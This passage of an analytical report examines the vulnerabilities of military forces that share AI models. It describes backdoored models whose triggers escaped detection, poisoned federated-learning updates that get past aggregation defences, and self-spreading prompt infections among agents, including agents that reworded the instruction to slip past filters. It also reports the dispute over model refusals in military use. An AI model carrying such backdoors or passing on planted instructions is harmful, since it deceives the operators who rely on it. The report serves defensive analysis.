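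Automated methods that used the model's weights to search for a trigger never found the planted one. A simpler test, which ranked about 24,000 random words and word fragments by how often each one caused the bad behaviour, put the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list, which a real defender could not do without already knowing it. In one model, 97% of the random strings also caused the bad behaviour, so the trigger's first place was not evidence that the test had identified it.

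In the tests, some poisoned models misbehaved in response to a wide range of odd inputs, and some had unusual scores on a test of truthfulness. A force could treat either as a warning sign and reject the model without finding the trigger. But Hughes and colleagues found no method that reliably exposed every backdoor. Staged release would not help much either, because an enemy can wait to use the trigger until every drone has the new version.

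### Poisoned updates in federated learning

Inspecting the data is harder in federated learning, because each site keeps its recordings and sends the central computer only its changes to the model. An intruder who controls one site can send a harmful update, which the central computer must check without the recordings used to produce it.

The basic way to combine updates is to average them. Suppose ten sites report how much to change one weight, and nine report 1 while the tenth reports 1,000. The average is about 101, almost entirely because of the tenth site, while the median, or middle value, is still 1. In tests of a defence called *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026), hostile sites reduced a model that used plain averaging to about 46% accuracy on one set of images. A good backdoor is harder to notice than a drop that large because it leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged.

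Researchers have argued about this danger for years. The survey *SoK* (2026) cites a 2019 paper titled *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026) divides the defences into two main groups. Robust aggregation reduces the influence of unusual updates. For example, a trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging, and Krum picks an update that lies close to many others. Detection methods try to identify and remove hostile updates.

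According to *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark that compares attacks and defences under the same conditions, the older defences have serious gaps. Trimmed means and medians fail against an attacker who sends many slightly altered updates, because none of them is unusual enough to discard. Krum stops that attack but fails against a few large updates that resemble one another, because it favours similar updates. None of the robust aggregation methods it tested reliably stopped attackers who adapted to the defence.

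Newer methods use more information than the size of an update. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) describes FLTrust, which gives the central computer a small trusted data set to compare updates against. A 2025 method cited in *SoK* checks which direction each update pushes the model, and another estimates what kind of data each site holds. FilterFL tries to extract what each update adds to the model and exclude the parts that carry a backdoor. In its developers' own tests, *Resilient Federated Chain* withstood both crude disruption and a backdoor attack. Any of these methods could still have a weakness like Krum's that appears only under a different attack.

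A navy would also risk discarding the updates it most wants to learn from. Suppose 48 of its 50 sites train on recordings made over sand and two on recordings made over rock. The two rock updates will look unusual, and a trimmed mean may discard them as if they were hostile. The model would then stay weak over rock, the kind of gap fleet learning should close. With a method like FLTrust, the navy could avoid this by including rock in its trusted data set.

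Another weakness is that the guarantees of FLTrust and related methods depend, according to *Beyond Corner Patches*, on only a limited number of sites being hostile. That assumption is reasonable if an intruder has to break into each site separately. But if all 50 sites run the same supplier's training software, one break-in at the supplier could corrupt all of their updates, leaving no honest majority to compare them with.

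### A simple model of spread

An attack can also begin after a model is in use. An agent may read a message that changes its behaviour and tells it to pass the message on. The weights stay the same, and the infection is in the agent's messages, memory or standing instructions. A basic equation from the study of disease describes how such an infection might spread:

dc/dt = bc(1 − c) − gc.

Here *c* is the share of copies affected, *b* is the rate at which an affected copy passes the infection on when all the others are clean, and *g* is the rate at which affected copies recover. The first term is largest when there are many affected copies and many clean ones for them to infect. The second is the number of recoveries, which happen when, for example, someone restarts a copy with a clean memory.

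If *b* is 0.5 an hour and *g* is 0.1 an hour, an affected copy surrounded by clean ones infects another about every two hours and stays affected for ten hours on average. The affected share *c* stops growing when new infections equal recoveries, at *c* = 1 − *g*/*b*, or 80%. If one copy in 1,000 is affected at the start, about 5% are affected after ten hours and 76% after a day.

If *g* rises to 0.6, a copy recovers after an hour and forty minutes on average, usually before it has infected another. The infection then dies out from any starting level, although slowly at first. If the affected share starts small, it halves about every seven hours.

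Smaller improvements help much less. Doubling the recovery rate from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the long-run share only from 80% to 60%. A force therefore has to make recovery faster than spread, either by repairing copies more quickly or by limiting their contact, for instance through quarantine, which the Army has used on one of its applications.

The equation assumes that any copy can reach any other, that all copies are equally easy to infect, and that a repaired copy can be infected again. The second assumption is more plausible when the models are identical, because a message that misleads one copy will probably mislead another in the same situation. Each copy's instructions and memory still affect how easily it is infected.

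### Simulations of agents that share a model

Researchers have simulated this kind of spread since at least 2024. In *Agent Smith* (2024), agents chat in random pairs, and the agent asking questions can infect the one answering. This random pairing is close to the assumption in the equation. An infection that spreads faster than agents recover grows exponentially at first.

Agents in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) instead pick up the infection from shared files and other stored material. The first infected agent passed it to at least one other in 78% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. The infection then spread roughly linearly, reaching about one new agent every two time steps, because agents catch it only when they open infected material. The equation would overestimate how fast an infection spreads in such a system.

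The study also repeated the simulation with different models, keeping every agent in the same position. The infection reached nearly every agent with GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but with GPT-5.6 Luna some agents at the edge of the network always stayed uninfected. A force that uses one model everywhere therefore depends heavily on that model's resistance. Agents running DeepSeek often kept the hostile goal but reworded the instruction to pass it on, so a filter that looked for the original wording might have missed them.

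In *Mind Viruses* (2026), researchers largely prevented infection by adding a one-paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' standing instructions. Telling agents that their messages came from an untrusted network also helped. More capable models were not consistently more resistant.

In many cases the warned agent also cured the infected one by persuading it to rewrite its instructions. Unlike a restart, this requires contact between a clean agent and an affected one, so it subtracts from *b* in the equation. If the spread rate is 0.5 and clean agents cure affected ones at a rate of 0.3, the net spread rate is 0.2, and with *g* at 0.1 the long-run share falls from 80% to 50%. But an attacker who knows about the warning can write a message to get around it. *Prompt Infection* (2024) raises the same concern about its own defence, which labels messages from other agents. Together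 with other measures, the labels significantly reduced infection, but the researchers had written the attacks by hand, and automatically generated ones might get past the labels.

*Position* (2026), a paper on how groups of agents interact, reports that large models in a group reach almost complete agreement and correct very few of one another's errors, while small models stay more independent. This is possibly because larger models argue more persuasively for wrong answers. The agents in *Mind Viruses* had been told what to watch for, which may explain why they resisted while agents elsewhere went along with the group.

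### Teams with and without a coordinator

Ordinary mistakes can also spread through a team of agents. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues from Google and MIT compared one agent working alone with four kinds of team. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks included financial analysis, programming and planning in a computer game.

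| Arrangement | How the agents work | Error amplification | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Alone | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent team | Separately, with the answers joined unchecked | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised team | By discussing the task with one another | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Team with a coordinator | Through a central agent that assigns and checks work | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Mixed team | With a coordinator and some direct messages | 5.1 | 45.2% |

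The coordinator reduced error amplification from 17.2 to 4.4 because it could catch mistakes before they reached the final answer. It was especially good at catching omissions, such as when an agent left out a fact the team had already established.

The researchers estimated the 17.2 figure from records of the agents' work, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent, not seventeen times as many. Once the researchers took other features of the teams into account, error amplification did not significantly predict how well a team performed. The independent agents' high figure reflects the lack of a check at the end. It can't come from one agent infecting another, because these agents never exchanged messages.

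The value of a coordinator also depended on the task. A coordinator improved performance by 81% in financial analysis, where agents could study different documents at the same time. In the planning game, where each step depends on the previous one, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams with a coordinator also needed almost four times as many turns as a single agent, which could be a problem on a slow military link.

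The result supports having something check the work of a force's agents, but it doesn't support trusting everything to one central agent. Kim and colleagues tested accidental errors in teams of up to nine agents, with no intruder. An intruder who controlled the coordinator could send the same false instruction to every agent. A coordinator running the same model as the agents below it might also miss the same errors they do, so checks by people or by simple fixed rules would still be useful.

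### What may differ on a closed military network

A closed network has no connection to the public internet, so an enemy can't corrupt a model there just by publishing 250 web pages. The enemy needs an insider, a supplier or some way to influence what the sensors record. But closing the network does not remove a backdoor that was already in a commercial model when the force installed it. The figure of 250 also comes from models that read text, so it is weak evidence of how many false sonar images would corrupt a mine detector.

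The values of *b* and *g* could be very different too. Many military messages have fixed fields, such as position, speed and time, which leave little room for a hidden instruction. Staff also approve some messages before they go out. Fixed fields and staff approval would both make the compromise spread more slowly than it does among agents that chat freely. Chatbots that read long reports, like the one behind the false report about the Chinese ship, are more like the agents in the civilian experiments.

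If jamming halves both the spread rate and the recovery rate, the infection takes twice as long to grow but still reaches the same 80%. Jamming makes things worse if nearby drones can still communicate with one another but the repair has to come from a distant headquarters. With *b* still at 0.5 and *g* down to 0.02, the long-run infected share is 96%. A drone that keeps a clean copy of its software and instructions on board can recover without the link to headquarters.

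An armed force could measure these values itself, since the civilian experiments can't provide them. During an exercise, it could give one agent a harmless marker phrase, count how many others repeat it, and time how long staff take to remove it everywhere. The results would apply only to that network and that model, and the force would have to repeat the test after a major update.

### Digital systems as first targets

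If one attack can disable a whole force, an enemy has a reason to make it at the start of a war. Jacquelyn Schneider, a scholar of digital warfare, made this argument in a 2016 report published by the think tank CNAS. She warned that as the American military comes to depend on digital systems, it becomes both more effective and more vulnerable to a pre-emptive attack. *America's Digital Dependency and the Capability/Vulnerability Paradox*, published in The National Interest, explains that the enemy is tempted to strike first, and that the dependent country may do the same because it fears losing its systems.

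Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country wins a war 90% of the time if its shared system works and 40% of the time if it doesn't. An enemy that destroys the system first raises its own chances from 10% to 60%. If the country has good fallback modes and still wins 80% of the time without the system, the enemy gains only ten percentage points by striking first, which may not be worth the risk. The temptation to strike first therefore depends on how badly the force fights without its shared system, and the force can reduce that temptation by improving its fallback modes while keeping the system.

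The structure of a network also affects how much damage a failure or attack can do. Schneider (2026) extends her argument to nuclear forces, where she thinks digital modernisation has turned a strength into a vulnerability. In Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), a podcast about the essay, she uses percolation theory, the mathematics of how networks break up as their parts fail. If 100 drones depend on one server, a single random breakdown is unlikely to hit the server, but an attacker will aim for it. If the drones can pass messages to one another, losing any one machine does little damage. However, the extra connections would also give an infection more ways to spread.

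One objection is that cyberattacks may not do enough damage to make a first strike worthwhile. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists "low-impact reversible effects" among the characteristics of cyber conflict. An attacker who disabled a network for an hour, about as long as Starlink was down in August 2025, would have to take advantage of the outage immediately. The attacker also couldn't be sure the cyberattack would work, and a failed attempt would start a war against an opponent at full strength. Bombing a data centre does more lasting damage, but it is an open act of war that invites retaliation.

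In the podcast, Schneider argues that common ideas about how cyber operations affect nuclear stability are often wrong, and she treats deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation as separate dangers. She does not claim that every cyber operation leads to war. The 2026 Iran war shows that data centres are wartime targets, but it is weak evidence that they tempt a country to start a war, as her first-strike argument holds. Iran aimed at commercial data centres early in the war, after the United States and Israel had attacked.

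Corrupting data is less conspicuous than destroying machines. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that adversaries will attack the information that military AI learns from and analyses, as well as networks, data centres and undersea cables. This is easier when forces mix their own intelligence with commercial and public sources, because an enemy can fill the public sources with forged documents and synthetic images. An enemy who intends only to mislead a targeting system could cause civilian deaths or escalation that he did not want.

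Schneider's argument only partly fits poisoning. An enemy can poison a model in peacetime and the system keeps running, so there may be no obvious first strike to answer. The backdoor may not last, though, since retraining on clean data can weaken it and a new model can replace the poisoned one. An enemy who expects a war soon might want to use the backdoor while it still works, but using it could reveal it, which is a reason to wait until the fighting starts.

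## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and its move to several suppliers

A military can lose the use of a model without any enemy attack, by falling out with the company that makes it. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. Claude was already part of the software that American commanders use to choose targets, and the war with Iran began the next day. More than seven months passed before the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Claude.

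### How Claude came to be inside Maven

Many of Claude's military users reached it through Maven Smart System, which grew out of a Pentagon programme begun in 2017. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, which carries a BBC report, describes how the parts work together. Analysts use Maven to find and organise satellite imagery and drone footage. The material then goes to Claude or another language model for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials also often used the software to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, describes this use as closer to a chatbot than to an agent working by itself, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

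American intelligence and defence agencies adopted Claude in steps, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists as undisputed facts. They began using it in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it reached an agreement with the Pentagon's AI office worth up to $200 million. Meanwhile, contractors built Claude into their own products. By February 2026 it was the "single most widely deployed AI system in the U.S. military", retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

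None of these steps was a decision to rely on one model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, now calls that reliance a mistake, whatever one thinks of the dispute. Vincent quotes him as saying the Pentagon was "solely reliant on one model", and that the model might have fallen behind its rivals. "Solely" is probably too strong for the whole department, since the BBC's sources mention other language models in Maven.

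### Two limits and a deadline

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

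The capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, increased the tension. A senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked someone at Palantir whether Claude had been used in the raid. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), the official worried that Claude might unexpectedly block some uses, but added that there would have to be "an orderly replacement". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never objected to a particular military operation.

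When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He said he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. The government normally keeps that label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply the model without limits, which would treat the company as essential rather than as a danger to national security. Amodei refused on 26 February, and Trump announced the ban the next day, more than an hour before the deadline.

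The Pentagon argues that the military answers to elected leaders and the law, and that a company's terms of service should not add further limits. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), it said the dispute was about "one fundamental principle", the freedom to use technology for all lawful purposes. Michael made a more practical argument on CNBC in November, saying that the department's supply chain consists largely of weapons developers, so a model they can't use for their work is a risk to it. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those bans would cover far more military work than the two limits in the court record, and he may have meant the company's ordinary commercial terms.

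Anthropic's case is mainly about what its models can do. Amodei wrote to Michael that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also objected to relying on the law to limit surveillance. He argued that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways legislators did not foresee, so a lawful use could still be an abuse. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

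Neither argument really refutes the other. The military may have the right to attempt a task that a model does badly, and a supplier may know its model's weaknesses without having authority over how a country fights.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's wider ban in the spring and ruled on 27 August that the government had acted illegally. She found that it wanted to make a public example of a critic, which violated the company's right to free speech. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that description.

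In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, even without a bad motive. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon feared loss of life if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, and that the majority found this fear reasonable.

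Refusal is a real danger in a shared model because every copy with the same weights will tend to refuse the same requests, perhaps in several headquarters on the same night. The evidence that Claude Gov would have refused requests this way is weak. The government relied heavily on an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with its partners to resolve it. Other companies' models carry the same danger, because every supplier's training affects what its model will refuse. In the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A force can find out what a model will refuse only by testing it with requests like those it would make in a real operation.

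The government also gave up its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after installation. Starlink's owner can switch off the service, but Anthropic has no access to Claude Gov once it is running on a national security system. The company can't directly see how the Pentagon uses the model or technically enforce its two limits. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. If the company had withdrawn, the Pentagon would have kept a working model, but it would have grown steadily more out of date.

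On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In late November both rulings still stood, so the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it.

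### What it took to remove Claude

Hegseth allowed six months for the handover. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered the removal of all Anthropic products within 180 days, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. That period ended around 30 August. The department missed that date, worked towards a new deadline of 30 September, and announced on 5 October, 220 days after Trump's order, that it had stopped using the products.

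A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model is simple, and that the hard part is reworking what people have built around the old one. Maven used multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). A prompt is a written instruction to the model, and a workflow links several prompts so that one answer becomes the input for the next step.

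A workflow might have the model list every vehicle in a batch of reports, then match the list to a map and draft a brief. Its developers have adjusted the prompt's wording until Claude reliably marks doubtful sightings with a question mark. A new model might leave those sightings out without causing a crash, so the brief would omit vehicles that an officer would have wanted to check. Small differences also add up over a chain of steps. If each of five steps works 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works about 90% of the time. At 95% a step, that falls to 77%. Engineers therefore have to test whole workflows, even if the new model scores well on a general benchmark.

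In March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago".

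Other accounts are hard to reconcile with this. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude for research, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran in the week before its October announcement. They may have been describing the last tenth of the classified work, or systems that Michael wasn't counting. When CNBC asked him in November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities". He didn't seem to rule out other uses, although the department had said it no longer used any Anthropic products.

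The cost of the change is not public, nor is any comparison of the old and new models. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. But he is defending his own department's decision, and users can prefer a model that makes more mistakes. A former senior official told the BBC that there had been concern at first about moving to OpenAI and other tools.

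The Pentagon asked some contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic products, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. A company that never bought Claude may still use another firm's software that includes Claude, so it has to ask each of its suppliers before it can certify this.

The Pentagon had declared removing Claude too urgent to wait for a hearing with Anthropic, yet it kept using Claude in a war. This suggests that commanders expected a sudden loss of the model to do more harm than a few more months of using it. The model also kept running during the seven months it took to replace, so that figure doesn't show how a force would cope if it discovered a backdoor and wanted to switch the model off the same day. There is no public evidence of how well Maven works without a language model.

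### Several models on one platform

The Pentagon responded by bringing in more suppliers. It has signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI, and seven companies now have arrangements to put AI products on its classified networks. It uses GenAI.mil for everyday unclassified work. That platform opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and had more than a million users by early February. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to it at the end of August.

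Officials gave Vincent mixed reviews of GenAI.mil. One has told his team not to bring him any product they haven't run through AI at least once. After the false report about the Chinese ship, it would be sensible to also require someone to check what the AI changed. Another official pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. He complained that he could not connect GenAI.mil to his inbox or build agents with it. But the platform's staff were training sailors to build agents in July, so the available features probably vary between users.

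Having several models available limits the damage from some failures. If a bad update makes Gemini useless on GenAI.mil, people can switch to ChatGPT to write their emails. Access to other models helps much less when a targeting workflow is built around one model, unless engineers have already tested that workflow on a second.

Adding model suppliers also did not reduce dependence on Palantir. In March, as the Pentagon began replacing Claude, it reportedly made Maven a "program of record", which makes it easier for the whole military to adopt, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). Claude was one component of Maven, but if the Pentagon fell out with Palantir, it would have to replace the software that holds the workflows, the sensor connections and the screens that people have learned to use.

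Other governments face the same choice. On 27 November 2026, Poland signed a five-year deal for Maven worth about $300 million. Its defence minister promised that the servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces, who would hold "all the keys". Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* objects that this promise doesn't settle who writes and updates the software, or what Poland would do if it wanted to leave the deal in the third year. France announced in June that its domestic intelligence service would drop Palantir for a French supplier. The Polish minister argues that no European company offers an equivalent to Maven, and that NATO, whose operations command uses Maven, has already built it into its exercises.

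### Designing for replacement

Modular design makes replacement easier by dividing a system into parts with agreed connections between them. The US Air Force is trying this with its planned uncrewed combat aircraft, which will fly alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force owns a common design called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, which separates the software that keeps the aircraft flying from the software that decides how to carry out the mission. The mission software might send an instruction such as "fly to this point at this height", and the aircraft's controls work out how to move the wings and engine. Because the government owns the definition of these messages, a company can write mission software for an aircraft it didn't build.

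In February 2026 the Air Force announced that it had put Collins Aerospace's mission software on General Atomics' prototype and Shield AI's Hivemind software on Anduril's. Buying Anduril's aircraft therefore did not commit the Air Force to Anduril's Lattice software. Hivemind has also flown a modified F-16, a jet-powered target drone and Shield AI's own small V-BAT drone.

A common design saves much of the integration work but little of the testing. Suppose the Air Force has three autonomy programs and four types of aircraft. Without a common design, engineers would have to build up to 12 connections, one for each pairing. With a common design, they would build seven, one for each program and one for each type of aircraft. All 12 pairings would still need testing, because a program that flies one aircraft well may command another to turn more sharply than it can.

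The common design can also lead more aircraft to share one program. If every aircraft accepts Hivemind, the Air Force may use it on all of them for convenience, and one mistake in it could then affect aircraft from several manufacturers. The common design also lets the Air Force replace the faulty program or use different ones, but only if someone keeps the alternatives ready.

Language models can be hard to swap even though they all take in and produce text. The problem with Claude was that the agreed interface covered only the form of the messages. An interface can require a model to return a list of vehicles, but it can't guarantee that two models will classify the same sightings as doubtful. A buyer could reduce this problem by storing prompts outside any one model and keeping test cases with known answers for each workflow. When a new model arrived, engineers would run the tests first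 and rewrite only the prompts that failed.

### The price of a second supplier

A force with more suppliers will have more disputes and breakdowns, but each should do less damage. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance a year of becoming unusable because of a dispute, a bankruptcy or a security fault. If the force has one supplier and needs seven months to replace it, it will spend an average of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 months a year switching. With two suppliers, it can expect to lose one twice as often, but if it can move each workflow to the other model in two weeks, the average falls to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 months a year.

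Being able to switch suppliers in two weeks costs money. If a force has 200 workflows and each supplier updates its model four times a year, the force must run 800 workflow tests a year with one supplier and 1,600 with two. Each company's product also needs its own security review and trained staff. Results become harder to compare too. One model may label a vehicle a "probable" launcher where another labels it "possible", and a commander who receives both reports could mistake the difference in wording for a difference in evidence. A second supplier also gives less protection if models from different makers make the same mistakes.

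Paying for two models for every task would be wasteful, since a delay in summarising a training manual, for example, harms nobody. Losing the workflows that warn of incoming missiles could be disastrous, so a force could keep a tested second model for those and other tasks it would need in the first days of a war, and accept a slow replacement for the rest. It would also have to practise switching to the backup, which may otherwise fail for the same reasons that made Claude hard to remove.

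### Who should be able to restrict or withdraw a shared model

A supplier knows its model's weaknesses best and can refuse to sell the model for jobs it does badly. But such limits are a poor way to protect the public. Anthropic's refusal did not prevent the Pentagon from using AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons, because the department could turn to companies that accepted its terms. A supplier's limits may also be vague, so that an officer making an urgent decision has to guess whether an operation breaches the contract.

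The defence ministry is responsible for operations and can withdraw a model fastest. Even Judge Lin, who ruled against the Pentagon, wrote that it is free to choose its AI vendor. But the ministry also wants to use the model, which gives it a reason to play down warnings. If it can punish a supplier for setting limits, other suppliers may become less frank about what their models can't do. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the appeals court's reading could also apply to a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider that says it will cut off service over an unpaid bill.

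The two uses at the centre of this dispute concern citizens' rights and the decision to kill, and a legislature should settle them. A law on domestic surveillance would apply to every supplier's model, so the Pentagon couldn't avoid it by changing suppliers. It would also answer part of Anthropic's complaint, which was that existing law had not kept up with AI. But legislatures are slow, and a law can't list which version of a model is reliable enough for which task. That judgement would have to stay with people who test the model, using what the supplier knows about its faults.

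The rules for withdrawing a model should differ from the rules for restricting its use. A supplier should be able to stop selling updates, but a remote off switch for a model in use across a force would create a single point of failure that an intruder could also exploit. A contract could instead require the supplier to give notice and leave the last version running while the force finds a replacement. The Pentagon's experience with Claude suggests that six months' notice would be slightly too short.

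## Experiments on whether different models fail independently

The Pentagon now buys language models from several companies, so it can keep working if one of them withdraws. Having several models may not protect a force from mistakes, however, because a second model catches the first one's errors only if it gets those cases right. Researchers have found since the 1980s that separately developed programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

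### Two checks that each miss 1%

Suppose a navy runs two models over every sonar image and each misses 1% of the mines. If a miss by one model doesn't make a miss by the other more likely, both miss 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the mines, or one in 10,000.

Now suppose a tenth of each model's misses have a shared cause, such as a type of mine that neither model saw in training. Those mines, 0.1% of the total, get past both. Each model misses another 0.9% for its own reasons, and these misses coincide on about 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.008%, of the mines. In total, both models miss about 0.11% of the mines, or eleven in 10,000, which is eleven times as many as before.

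Two checks still miss far fewer mines than one, which would miss 100. But a third model with the same blind spot would reduce the joint misses only from 0.108% to 0.100%, because that blind spot causes nearly all of them.

The cause may lie in the mines and not in the models. Suppose a tenth of the mines are half buried in mud, and each model misses 10% of those and finds all the others. Each still misses 1% overall. Even if the models fail independently on the buried mines, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of all the mines. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general rule, which goes back to work by Eckhardt and Lee in 1985:

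P(both miss) = E[*a*(*x*)] × E[*b*(*x*)] + Cov(*a*(*x*), *b*(*x*)).

Here *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*) are the chances that each model misses object *x*, and E is the average over all objects. The covariance, Cov, is positive when the same objects tend to be hard for both models. In the mud example, the first term is 0.01% and the covariance is 0.09%, so most of the chance that both models miss a mine comes from the difficulty of the buried mines.

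### Twenty-seven programs written to one specification

Engineers once hoped to make critical software safer through N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority answer. The expected benefit depends on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

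Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read radar echoes, checked them against 15 conditions, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

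The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and on two of them eight programs failed. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Californian programs failed on all of them. If these two programs had failed independently, they would have shared an average of 0.3 failures.

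About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others.

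Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The researchers had tested one small problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines. They had concluded only that extra versions may add less reliability than the theory predicts, not that they are useless.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

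Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the same specification to AI programming tools, using 69 combinations of tool, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, whereas about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently.

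Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. One condition depends on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. Tools from different companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three programming languages. In 158 pairs of programs from different tools, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of these pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

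Ordinary acceptance testing would usually miss such a mistake. The worst majority votes in the experiment failed on 419 inputs in a million, and a program with that failure rate passes 200 random tests 92% of the time.

The researchers also combined the programs in every possible group of three and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and Ron and colleagues conclude that the method is worthwhile. These averages somewhat overstate the benefit, because one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the 387. Two sound programs easily outvote a program like that, but the group still fails when two of its members make the same mistake. The 32% of groups that failed at all did so about 416 times on average.

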